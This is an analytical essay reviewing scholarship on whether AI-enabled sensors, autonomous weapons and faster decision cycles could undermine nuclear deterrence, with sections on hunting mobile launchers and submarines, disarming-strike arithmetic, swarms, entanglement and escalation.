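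In the model, a 1985 attack with two warheads against each of 200 silos left 42 intact, while an attack with three modern submarine warheads per silo left none. Two per silo were enough if the attacker could quickly reassign a failed missile's target to a reserve missile. A new fuse, which adjusts the height of the explosion to correct for overshooting or undershooting, made even the Navy's smaller warheads effective, and two of them per silo destroyed all but one of the 200.

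More accurate weapons can also destroy targets with smaller explosions. Lieber and Press compared two hypothetical attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. In the first, ten 455-kiloton warheads produced fallout that killed millions of people across the peninsula. In the second, twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs, exploding too high to suck up much soil, also destroyed the sites, with deaths closer to those of a conventional campaign. Leaders may hold back from a first strike both because they fear retaliation and because it would kill millions, and Lieber and Press thought the second restraint was weakening.

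They treated the results as trends rather than predictions, and acknowledged that the victim might launch on warning. If it did, even an attacker sure of hitting every silo could hit empty ones. AI changes little for silos, since they stay where satellites first saw them, but it could matter much more for weapons that move.

### Hunting launchers before AI

In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a long-range missile carried on a truck. That July President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to find ways of attacking such targets. The programme required American forces to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile missiles, a standard Long and Green found in a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Destroying that share might have limited the damage in a nuclear war, but it would have fallen far short of disarming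 the Soviet Union.

Each mobile launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, which gave analysts more to look for, and any of them might use the radio. The launcher weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads. By listening to radio traffic over a long period, analysts could learn where the crews went and what code names they gave those places. The Pentagon also funded a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

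How well this worked is uncertain. The NSA history's two pages on the subject are blacked out, and some of the public evidence that the Americans located Soviet rail-mobile missiles comes from a Russian officer citing the Western press. Long and Green show that Washington made a great effort, but their evidence that it succeeded is much better for submarines than for mobile missiles.

Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green thought the war was a poor guide to hunting nuclear launchers. The Americans had not studied the launch sites beforehand, the Iraqis sent orders by landline and courier, and pilots had little reason to take great risks to destroy an inaccurate conventional missile. An attacker with nuclear weapons would also need to know only a launcher's rough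 position. Most of these points are fair. The landline point is weaker, because a state can bury cables to prepared sites on its own territory in peacetime, although its launchers would then have to stay near the cables to receive orders.

Lieber and Press assessed how newer sensors would perform in a hypothetical American hunt for North Korea's launchers. Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, and improved processing lets them detect moving trucks in a strip 150 km wide. Lieber and Press mapped the country's roads, worked out which stretches the mountains would hide, and counted 20 American and allied military and intelligence satellites. If all the owners shared their data, a satellite would pass within useful range as often as every 24 minutes. Four radar drones circling 80 km outside North Korea could continuously watch 54 per cent of the roads. Four stealthy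 drones inside the country could view 84 per cent within five minutes of a tip, and the two groups together could cover 97 per cent.

That last figure is the share of roads in view. The chance of finding a launcher would be lower, and the chance of destroying it lower still, since the drones would have to survive and someone would have to pick the launcher out of the traffic. Lieber and Press warned in a footnote against applying the result to Russia or China, which are larger and better defended. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thought readers could easily get an exaggerated impression for this reason, though he agreed that nuclear forces were becoming harder to protect.

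### What AI adds

Later writers described a more specific use for AI than Lieber and Press had. A military may have an image of a launcher and not know it because no one has looked at the image yet, and AI could search those unexamined images.

AI can sort the images. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in an interview recorded in November 2025. Winter-Levy said that the United States probably collects far more data than its analysts can process. It also has plenty of examples for training a program to recognize launchers, since China parades its own through Beijing.

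AI can also combine different kinds of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) identifies the main danger as algorithms that merge data from many sensors quickly enough to track launchers in almost real time. A faint radar return, a short radio signal and fresh tyre marks may together point to a launcher, even if each means little alone. The software can then direct a drone or a higher-resolution satellite to the next place to search.

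Suppose, using invented figures, that a region contains 100 launchers and 50,000 other heavy lorries, and that a program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for them. It will flag 99 launchers and 500 lorries, so about five alarms in six will be false. Now add a second type of sensor that has the same error rates but errs for unrelated reasons, and act only when the two agree. About 98 launchers and 5 lorries remain, which makes the list usable, though it misses one more launcher. This works only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated, and the owner of the launchers will try to fool both sensors at once.

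Software also cannot find something that no sensor recorded. If a launcher moved while the satellite was below the horizon, a better algorithm can only improve the guess about where it went.

### The last few launchers

Suppose that 100 launchers are on the road and that the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 5 survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.6 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance against each launcher, 1 survives on average and the chance that none does is 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each.

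Such rates are hard to reach because the attacker must detect each launcher, identify it, track it while a weapon is on its way, and hit it. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100, the chance of destroying any one launcher is about 96 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 2 per cent.

Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 36 per cent chance of destroying all 20 in an arsenal of that size. Lieber and Press have doubts about further arms reductions for the same reason, since each missile a country gives up leaves its opponent with one fewer to find.

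The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If a system worked perfectly on 95 days out of 100 and failed completely on the other 5, the attacker would still have a 95 per cent chance against each launcher, but would also have a 95 per cent chance of destroying the whole force and a 5 per cent chance of facing all of it. Real failures would fall somewhere between these cases, because a trick that fools the software once will probably fool it again. The attacker could not find out beforehand which case was closer to the truth because, as Winter-Levy pointed out, no one can rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets.

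A mobile launcher's last known position quickly goes out of date. A launcher travelling at 60 km/h for 20 minutes can be anywhere within 20 km of that position, an area of up to about 1,260 square km (π × 20²). Cutting the delay to 10 minutes reduces the area to about 314 square km. A road map narrows the search considerably, since such a heavy vehicle does not go far across country.

Without continuous tracking, the attacker would have to bombard the whole area. Geist and Lohn estimated that this would take three of the largest submarine warheads per launcher if the missile flight lasted ten minutes. Doubling the flight time would quadruple the area and require about a dozen warheads per launcher, or 1,200 for 100 launchers. The US Navy had 384 warheads of that type in 2016, according to figures Lieber and Press cite.

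Horowitz doubts the danger he describes because the attacker must track every launcher across a large country, send the positions to the strike forces, and get weapons there before the launchers move. Even a small chance of failure at any point may make a leader reconsider, because each surviving missile could destroy a city.

### Decoys, nets and the hunter's advantages

These calculations also assume that the hunted side does nothing new. Lalwani, citing work by the physicist Thomas MacDonald, wrote that it could cheaply hang netting over roads, build vehicles that look and behave like launchers, or, in a war, attack the satellites. Winter-Levy added that it could make its launchers faster. In the earlier example, 400 good decoys would leave the attacker with about 500 targets to strike instead of 100, and unsure whether any given one was real. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

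AI may also help states hide their forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports an argument by Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND study, that AI could make deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". The expert on generative networks at RAND's 2017 workshops had expected much the same.

Lieber and Press foresaw countermeasures but thought that the side hunting for nuclear forces would usually win. Hunters tend to be richer, and a country that is good at building sensors also knows how to defeat them. Their best argument was that hiding from one sensor often creates another danger. A launcher that keeps radio silence is harder to find, but it may not receive the order to fire. One that avoids coastal roads escapes offshore drones but is confined to a smaller area with the other launchers. Extra guards around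 a site can show that it is worth watching. The hunted side also has to defeat every sensor, including any it does not know about.

This reasoning is persuasive for North Korea but much less so for Russia or China, which can afford air defences, anti-satellite weapons and large numbers of decoys. Research on conventional war also suggests that a new sensor rarely decides the outcome by itself. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues treated air warfare as a competition between hiders and finders, and tested the idea on recent wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces. Armies that had not learned to hide suffered heavily because they lacked skill and equipment, which a determined state can correct.

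### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic waves, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it bends, scatters and mixes with the growing noise of shipping. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater.

For some years, though, the way sound travels in the deep ocean helped the US Navy track Soviet submarines. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. This bends sound waves back into a layer called the deep sound channel, where they can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. Long and Green describe how the navy laid networks of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, to use this channel. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom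 to threaten the United States. The hydrophones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then took over the tracking. Some American submarines followed their targets for an entire patrol, and in 1970 alone at least three ran into the submarines they were following.

Soviet missile submarines were therefore vulnerable, though most analysts thought otherwise, and for several years Moscow did not know how vulnerable they were. In the 1970s it began to deploy submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home, where the Soviet navy could protect them and shallow seas interfered with long-distance listening. Lieber and Press say the Soviets still took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. The Americans kept hunting the submarines with hydrophones towed behind ships and, reportedly, taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral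 David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled feeling comfortable that he could do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. Winter-Levy interprets this history as showing that the Americans were better at finding submarines than people realised, but never good enough for a disarming strike.

AI could help revive the old method. Horowitz describes sensors placed in advance at choke points such as the Greenland gap, with software to pick out a submarine's trace from the noise. This would work best against countries whose submarines have to use such passages. American submarines sail from both coasts directly into open ocean.

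Elsewhere, the hunter would need underwater drones in very large numbers. If one drone could hear a quiet submarine 10 km away, a generous assumption for a small machine, it would cover about 314 square km, and watching 30 million square km of ocean would take more than 95,000 drones at once. A drone small enough to escape notice has little room for batteries, so it cannot go fast or stay out for long. It also has trouble reporting what it hears. Radio barely penetrates seawater, sound carries little data and can reveal the sender, and a drone that comes up to transmit may lose its target. Horowitz concluded that better algorithms would not be enough without advances in batteries and electronics.

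Other proposals for finding submarines do not rely on sound. Payne had magnetic detection in mind, and radar satellites may also be able to pick up the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Winter-Levy thought that AI might combine such clues, but that navies could confuse it cheaply, for instance by playing submarine recordings through an underwater loudspeaker. Missing a target is more dangerous at sea than on land, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and one survivor could be enough to ruin the attacker. Winter-Levy cited a study in which Tom Stefanick judged that missile submarines would remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

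### If one country gets far ahead

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concluded that deterrence would probably hold. Even if AI is powerful, they argued, an attacker would have to do many separate things at once, rivals would have time to respond, and leaders would be unwilling to stake their countries on a program. Lalwani asked whether a president who heard that an AI system had located all of China's weapons with complete certainty would believe it. Both accepted that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion, because rivals might not have time to build countermeasures.

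*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) starts from that weakness. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accepts that most of the obstacles to a disarming strike exist but regards them as problems of cost. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would search for launchers and submarine wakes, and other satellites would use lasers to look for stationary submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines that the satellites found.

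Missile defence is the project that matters most to Pimpale's case. In the longer *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he says it makes the whole scheme viable because the attacker no longer has to destroy everything on the ground. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success by his figures. If the 5 launchers that survived in the earlier example each fire one warhead, and the attacker fires 8 interceptors at each warhead, the chance of stopping all 5 is about 99 per cent, assuming the shots are independent. Missile defence can thus turn a nearly successful strike into a completely successful one. But if one submarine with 200 warheads survives, 44 interceptors would stop only about 24 of them. Decoys released in space would lower both figures. To address these limits, Pimpale proposes a constellation of about 100,000 cheap interceptors in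 orbit.

Pimpale's evidence on cost does not quite support a tenfold reduction. In the accounts he uses from two rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration about another fifth. If AI did all of that work for nothing, production would still account for 31 to 51 per cent of the original cost, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects them to fall a lot, pointing out that an instrument satellites use to measure their orientation can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right about specialised components, but such savings are much less certain than those from automating a design office.

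He also weighs the attacker's costs against those of new silos, submarines and launchers, but leaves out netting and decoys, the cheapest countermeasures. Still, he has identified the right point of disagreement, which is how long the weaker side has to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument if it has ten years, but the history of the Soviet submarine force gives reason to doubt that two would be enough.

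### The forecasts and the record

Lieber and Press correctly expected sensors to become more numerous and persistent. They counted 20 military and intelligence radar satellites. By 2025 a single Finnish company, ICEYE, had launched more than 50. According to Pimpale, the American government will not launch the first satellite in its planned constellation for this kind of work until 2028.

Rose Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator of the New START arms treaty and then NATO's deputy secretary general, made the boldest forecast. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) predicted that the main nuclear powers would all become unable to hide their retaliatory forces at about the same time, 20 or 25 years later. She expected Russia and China to lose the ability to hide their mobile missiles in the "foreseeable future". The first forecast is for 2041 to 2046, so nobody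 can judge it yet, and the second is too vague to test. Her essay also includes a strong objection, which is that striking a large mobile force in real time would be extraordinarily difficult and perhaps impossible, even for an attacker able to detect it.

The best recent test on land came in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran. Israeli aircraft soon operated over much of the country with little opposition, and they hunted its mobile missile launchers for most of the twelve-day war. Israel estimated that it had put roughly half of the launchers out of action. Iran's salvoes became much smaller, but its missiles were still killing people in Israel on the last morning. Iran still had launchers when fighting resumed in 2026, although it had had months to repair and replace them.

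That rate is far better than in the Scud hunt of 1991, and it supports Long and Green's view that preparation and modern sensors make a large difference. It is also about the lowest rate that Reagan's planners would have accepted in 1985, and in a nuclear war, leaving half the launchers intact would be a catastrophe for the attacker. Israel also had advantages that no attacker could expect over Russia or China, and Iran had less reason to hide every launcher than it would have had if its missiles were nuclear.

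There is no public sign of a breakthrough in finding submarines at sea. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China have all kept investing in missile submarines, and the US Navy intends its next class to serve into the 2080s. Governments with access to the secret data evidently do not expect submarines to become easy to find soon. This is good but not conclusive evidence. Lieber and Press noted that concealment can fail without the owner knowing, as it did for the Soviet navy, and any country that found a way to track submarines would have strong reason to keep it secret.

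As of late 2026, the evidence favours the narrower claim that better sensors endanger small arsenals and make large ones more expensive to protect. It does not show that AI has exposed any great power's retaliatory forces.

### Vulnerability and the fear of it

Vulnerable nuclear forces do not always create pressure to use them early. Moscow felt no such pressure in the late 1960s because it did not know how vulnerable its missile submarines were. Geist and Lohn had warned that even a government whose weapons are safe may take dangerous precautions because it believes a rival's AI has found them.

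Long and Green explained how such a belief might grow. A government that has watched its rival spend heavily for years on finding nuclear weapons may wonder why the rival would do so if it thought a first strike irrational. In a crisis, that government might scatter its launchers, raise its alert level or give commanders the authority to fire. The rival's improved sensors would then detect the movement, and the rival's leaders might conclude that they had little time to act.

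Pimpale reaches a similar conclusion, though he takes the opposite view of the technology. He argues that even unfinished projects would give rivals reasons to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who expect deterrence to survive, also think AI could set off arms races and encourage riskier deployments. This agreement is more useful than any single forecast in the debate because it does not depend on who is right about the sensors.

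Past crises give some reason for calm. Ludvik pointed out that it has always been doubtful that small nuclear arsenals could survive an attack, and that stronger enemies considered destroying them in several crises but never did. He credited mainly conventional deterrence, but also alliances, norms and geography. But would-be attackers then had less reason to trust their information, and he left open how far the same restraints would hold as that information improved.

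Gottemoeller proposed an agreement not to target retaliatory forces, backed by exchanges of information and perhaps by limits on some technologies. But satellites, drones and accurate missiles are also the basis of modern conventional warfare, so Lieber and Press doubted that the United States would stop improving them, whatever it decided about nuclear strategy. Pimpale added that a country with a clear lead would have little incentive to sign.

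## Since 2017: machine-speed war and the time to decide

AI could leave leaders less time for a nuclear decision even if it never finds a hidden missile. Writers often call this "compressed decision time", a phrase that covers two processes. In one, a runaway battle, autonomous weapons in a conventional war react to each other too fast for any commander to stop them. In the other, leaders who fear that a fast war could defeat or kill them before they respond may arrange beforehand to fire nuclear weapons early, or to let subordinates fire them. Governments would choose these arrangements, probably in peacetime, and could reverse them, whereas nobody would choose a runaway battle, which might be over in seconds.

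### Swarms and the flash crash

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the runaway battle. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a scholar of international relations, both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and wrote the paper to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Following a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, they distinguished crisis instability from arms-race instability, in which one state deploys a weapon, a rival responds, and the first state deploys still more in response. Each kind of instability can worsen the other. The Cold War arms race produced missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which made a first strike more attractive because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. Fear of a first strike, in turn, motivated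 states to build nuclear submarines.

Altmann and Sauer expected an arms race in autonomous weapons because autonomy is largely software, which is easy to copy and can be stolen over a network. The number of countries with remotely controlled armed drones had already risen from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries because they can react faster than remotely controlled drones, which have to wait for a signal to reach the operator and for the operator to think. Robert Work said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but he admitted that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to do so.

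To illustrate crisis instability, Altmann and Sauer imagined two swarms of armed drones close together when both governments think war may break out. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the shooting. Neither side could rehearse the encounter, because that would require the other's software.

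Their evidence that programs can run away like this came from commerce. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

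The exchange could impose that pause because everyone who traded there had accepted its rules. Altmann and Sauer pointed out that states have no such authority above them. A state could build a pause into its own weapons, but it would have to worry that its opponent had not.

The analogy is good evidence that a collapse can happen without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence of how a battle between drones would become a nuclear war. Drones run out of power and ammunition, and once they have destroyed each other, leaders may have hours to consider the loss of some machines. The battle would lead to nuclear war only if the swarms hit something on which nuclear deterrence depends, or if leaders treated the battle as a reason to escalate.

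Altmann and Sauer did discuss attacks on nuclear forces. Swarms could attack missiles, antennas or the sensors of a command system. An attacker might have little confidence in disarming an opponent this way, but the possibility alone would make nuclear rivals more nervous. Cheap swarms that are hard to defend against and put no soldiers at risk would also tempt a state to attack first. Altmann and Sauer did not expect these escalatory mechanisms to operate when only one side had autonomous weapons, a limit that matters for later evidence.

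They also considered an agreement among the leading powers to keep swarms apart and bar them from targeting nuclear weapons, but doubted that any state would give up so much capability. A ban would also be hard to verify, because an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. They therefore proposed a sealed digital record of every attack, which a state would hand over to an international monitor if others suspected that a machine had chosen the target. The record might deter cheating, but it could not stop an exchange already under way.

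### The fear of losing quickly

Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" considered how operational speed and reduced human control might affect deterrence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports in *Risky Business* that he said an army fighting at machine speed may win sooner but may also lose sooner.

A government that expects a conventional war to last for weeks can expect time to see that it is losing, seek terms, and threaten to use nuclear weapons if it thinks a threat might help. If it believes it could lose in a day, with its capital and communications under attack from the first hour, it may get none of these chances. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes two likely responses: adopting launch on warning, or pre-delegation, which means authorising commanders in advance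 to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Either would leave the country at constant risk of a mistake, even if the fast war never came.

Leaders have responded to such fears before. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, when bombers were still the main threat, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared decapitation. These precedents make Horowitz's mechanism believable, but they also mean that if a state loosened its controls, it would be hard to know how much AI had contributed.

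Horowitz was less gloomy than his title suggests. According to *Article Review 137* (Grauer 2020), which reviews the journal issue containing his article, he thought autonomous weapons unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term but was less sure about the long term. In a crisis, their speed might tempt a commander to strike first. But the commander might also hesitate, not knowing whether his own weapons would work or how the enemy had programmed its weapons to respond.

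By 2026 Horowitz had further doubts. War plans involving nuclear weapons often start from a conventional war that has gone badly, so planners already allow for defeat and hurried decisions. Leaders also dislike arrangements that limit their options. He concluded that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A government whose submarines will survive could lose an army in a day and still retaliate against a nuclear attack a week later.

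This is convincing for the United States or Russia, but less so for Pakistan, which relies on nuclear weapons partly to stop an invasion by India's larger conventional forces. Even if every Pakistani missile survived a very fast war, the territory they were meant to protect might already be lost.

### A time budget for a missile attack

If leaders want to fire before an opponent's missiles land, their time to decide is what remains of the flight time after the other necessary steps:

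time to decide = flight time − detection − assessment − sending the order and launching

Altmann and Sauer give flight times of 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles, depending on where they are launched. The lengths of the other steps differ between countries and are partly secret, so the table uses invented figures for them: 2 minutes to detect the launch, 6 to assess it and reach the leader, and 5 to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos.

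| Case | Flight time | Detection | Assessment | Order and launch | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant launch | 30 min | 2 min | 6 min | 5 min | 17 min |
| Distant launch, assessment twice as fast | 30 min | 2 min | 3 min | 5 min | 20 min |
| Nearby launch | 10 min | 2 min | 6 min | 5 min | None (3 min short) |
| Nearby launch, assessment twice as fast | 10 min | 2 min | 3 min | 5 min | None (0 min) |

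Software that halves the time for assessment gives the leader three more minutes, far fewer than the twenty lost if the attacker launches from closer. Even if every other step were instantaneous, the leader would have only the missile's flight time to decide. AI does little to shorten that time, which for a ballistic missile depends on its rocket and its path.

The table therefore supports a reply that several scholars have made to the warnings about speed. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability. Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green had already argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation, but that autonomous systems, properly used, could give decision-makers more time in a crisis. In his 2026 article, Horowitz drew on the psychologist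 Daniel Kahneman to explain the benefit. People under time pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgments, and a few minutes gained by detecting a launch sooner might let them reason more carefully.

The reply's arithmetic is sound, provided that the faster assessment is also correct, but it is less certain what governments would do with the extra minutes. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson 2024) takes this objection from Robert Jervis, who compared nuclear crises to Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes do not make the game safer, because the drivers go faster to be just as frightening. A government with better warning might likewise press its rival harder.

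A change of policy could add far more time than any program. The deadline in the table applies only to a leader who insists on launching before the missiles land. A leader willing to absorb the attack can decide afterwards, as long as enough weapons and some means of ordering their use will survive.

### Attacks on shared command systems

The table also assumes that the warning sensors are working, but they might be among the first targets in a conventional war. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018, *International Security*) examined this danger. Acton uses "entanglement" to mean links between nuclear and non-nuclear forces, such as satellites, radars and communications that serve both.

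American early-warning satellites, for instance, watch for nuclear attack but also alert the defences that shoot down conventional missiles. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles reach bases in the region. Officials in Washington might take the attack on their nuclear warning system as a sign that a nuclear strike was coming. Acton called this "misinterpreted warning".

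He saw another danger that would remain even if Washington understood China's purpose. The United States plans for damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible if a war turns nuclear. It would need the same satellites and communications to find mobile missiles. As it lost those systems, its leaders might feel they had to act soon or give up the option for good. Acton later added a preface because readers had taken him to mean that such an operation could work. He thought it would almost certainly fail, but that political leaders might not fully understand this and might be reluctant to abandon the option.

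American attacks could frighten the other side in similar ways. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) describe Russian radars that track both objects in space and incoming missiles. The United States might destroy them to protect its satellites, and Moscow might take this as the opening of a nuclear attack. Some Chinese missiles come in nuclear and conventional versions that look much alike, so an American pilot could destroy a nuclear one by mistake. A country that finds foreign code in its command network may not be able to tell whether it is meant to collect intelligence or disable the system. Acton and colleagues also expected navies to use underwater drones more aggressively than crewed submarines, and a drone hunting attack submarines looks the same as one hunting missile submarines.

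Of all this, only the more capable drones require AI. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer made the connection to AI in a June 2025 SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. They were concerned with AI that has no nuclear role. If it makes conventional or cyber operations more effective, or only makes them seem so, both the user and the opponent may think that an attack on shared systems is likely to succeed. They also warned about decision-support programs, which analyse information and recommend actions. An officer may be inclined to act on a recommendation even if nobody can explain it.

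Speed could also make entanglement worse in a more mundane way. A targeting staff that considers 20 sites in a ten-hour day has half an hour to ask whether each one plays some part in the enemy's nuclear forces. If software proposes 400, the same staff has 90 seconds for each. The software could do some of the checking by comparing every target with a list of sites to avoid, and it might catch more than a tired officer would, but somebody has to compile the list. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many other networks feed into them, so an enemy's list is bound to have gaps.

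In the same journal issue as Horowitz's article, Jacquelyn Schneider argued that forces which depend on a few central information systems are especially dangerous in a crisis. As Grauer summarises her case, the enemy has a reason to strike those systems early, and the owner has a reason to act before losing them. Networks without a vulnerable centre give neither side the same incentive. Running military AI from a handful of data centres would therefore be the more dangerous choice.

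### Misjudgment, disinformation and small wars

Acton's examples involve physical attacks, while Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, focused more on what leaders believe during a war. He argued that AI would aggravate three causes of inadvertent escalation that the political scientist Barry Posen had identified during the Cold War: the security dilemma, the "fog of war" (the confusion of fighting) and military doctrines that favour attack.

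His best evidence is his finding that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections of budgets and programmes. Geist and Lohn's warning about overrated software therefore also applies to the fear of losing quickly.

The argument about disinformation is looser. Johnson suggested that a state, or a third party that wanted two others to fight, could spread false reports of a nuclear explosion or of missiles leaving their bases. AI would make the reports more convincing and spread them further. Officials with little time to decide would have to use some of it checking the reports, while a frightened public demanded action. He pointed to the false missile alert sent to phones in Hawaii in 2018 and to the 2019 crisis after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir. In that crisis, false and doctored images circulated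 online during an Indian election campaign and added to calls for retaliation against Pakistan.

Neither case is strong evidence about AI. The authorities issued the Hawaiian alert by mistake, and it caused panic but no military action. In the Kashmir crisis, a real attack had killed Indian security personnel, and the Indian government had political reasons to punish Pakistan regardless of what people were sharing on their phones. Johnson acknowledged that the effect of these techniques in a nuclear crisis was untested.

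Johnson's 2024 article discusses the stability–instability paradox, an idea associated with the political scientist Glenn Snyder. If two states can both retaliate after any nuclear attack, neither is likely to start an all-out war. But because both know this, they may feel safer starting small ones. Scholars disagree about how dangerous these small wars are. In what Johnson calls the red-line model, the nuclear stalemate limits escalation, so the risk that a small war will turn nuclear is negligible. In the brinkmanship model, every small war carries an unavoidable risk of nuclear war, which states exploit to win concessions.

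Johnson sides with the brinkmanship model. He thinks AI-enabled weapons make limited wars faster and more complex, and so harder to control. To illustrate this, he wrote two fictional accounts of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, both ending in nuclear use. He presents them as a way to test assumptions, not as predictions. Fiction can show that a chain of events is coherent, and it may alert planners to steps they had overlooked, but it cannot show how likely the chain is, because the writer has chosen the ending.

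The paradox complicates Horowitz's reassuring conclusion. Secure nuclear forces may make a government more careful about automating its nuclear command, but also more willing to risk limited wars in which autonomous weapons would fight each other.

### Technology or politics

Caitlin Talmadge questioned whether new weapons cause escalation. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), published in the same issue as Horowitz's and Schneider's articles, she examined three Cold War cases. She concluded that technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient, and that it seldom drove escalation that leaders could otherwise have avoided.

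One of Talmadge's cases is MC 48, the strategy NATO adopted in 1954. *The People Behind the Guns*, a South Asian Voices review of her article, explains that MC 48 relied on massive nuclear retaliation when the means of carrying it out were still rudimentary. As the weapons improved and the strategy became more feasible, officials grew more cautious about it. If technology had been driving the threats, officials should have become bolder. In a talk on the research, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, she added that where new technologies did contribute to escalation, policymakers had usually created that connection deliberately.

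South Asian Voices accepts most of this and finds a similar pattern in the region. Pakistan drew up the plan for its 1999 operation in the Kargil district of Kashmir before its nuclear tests, and the operation's political aims were older still. But the review argues that technology may matter more between India and Pakistan than it did between the superpowers. The two countries are neighbours, fight repeatedly along a disputed border and are unequal in strength, so even a modest technological improvement on one side can make the other fear a first strike.

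There are other reasons to be cautious about Talmadge's conclusion. If escalation sometimes requires a technology, limiting that technology could sometimes prevent escalation, even when the motive is political. The conclusion also rests on only three cases, none of which ended in nuclear war. Grauer observed that the issue's articles mostly covered one technology at a time, whereas armed forces will use several together.

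Her evidence applies much better to the fear of losing quickly than to the runaway battle. Launch on warning and pre-delegation are policies, and leaders who adopt them are making the kind of choice she found behind Cold War escalation. Two swarms can start shooting at each other without a political decision. People made nearly all the decisions to escalate during the Cold War, so its history offers little guidance on what happens when software makes one.

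### AI in recent wars

Armed forces now use AI routinely in conventional war, mainly to analyse intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. They also say that nuclear uses of AI have been a lower priority for the department than planning, intelligence, operations and office work. By their account, AI is reaching conventional warfare first, which is where Altmann and Sauer, as well as Horowitz, expected the trouble to start.

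Some evidence suggests that AI has sped up targeting. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that the military had once identified about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a software system produced 100 in a day, about half of which the military attacked. His figures describe how quickly one part of a military staff could work, but they are not evidence that the war as a whole moved faster or that leaders on either side had less time to think.

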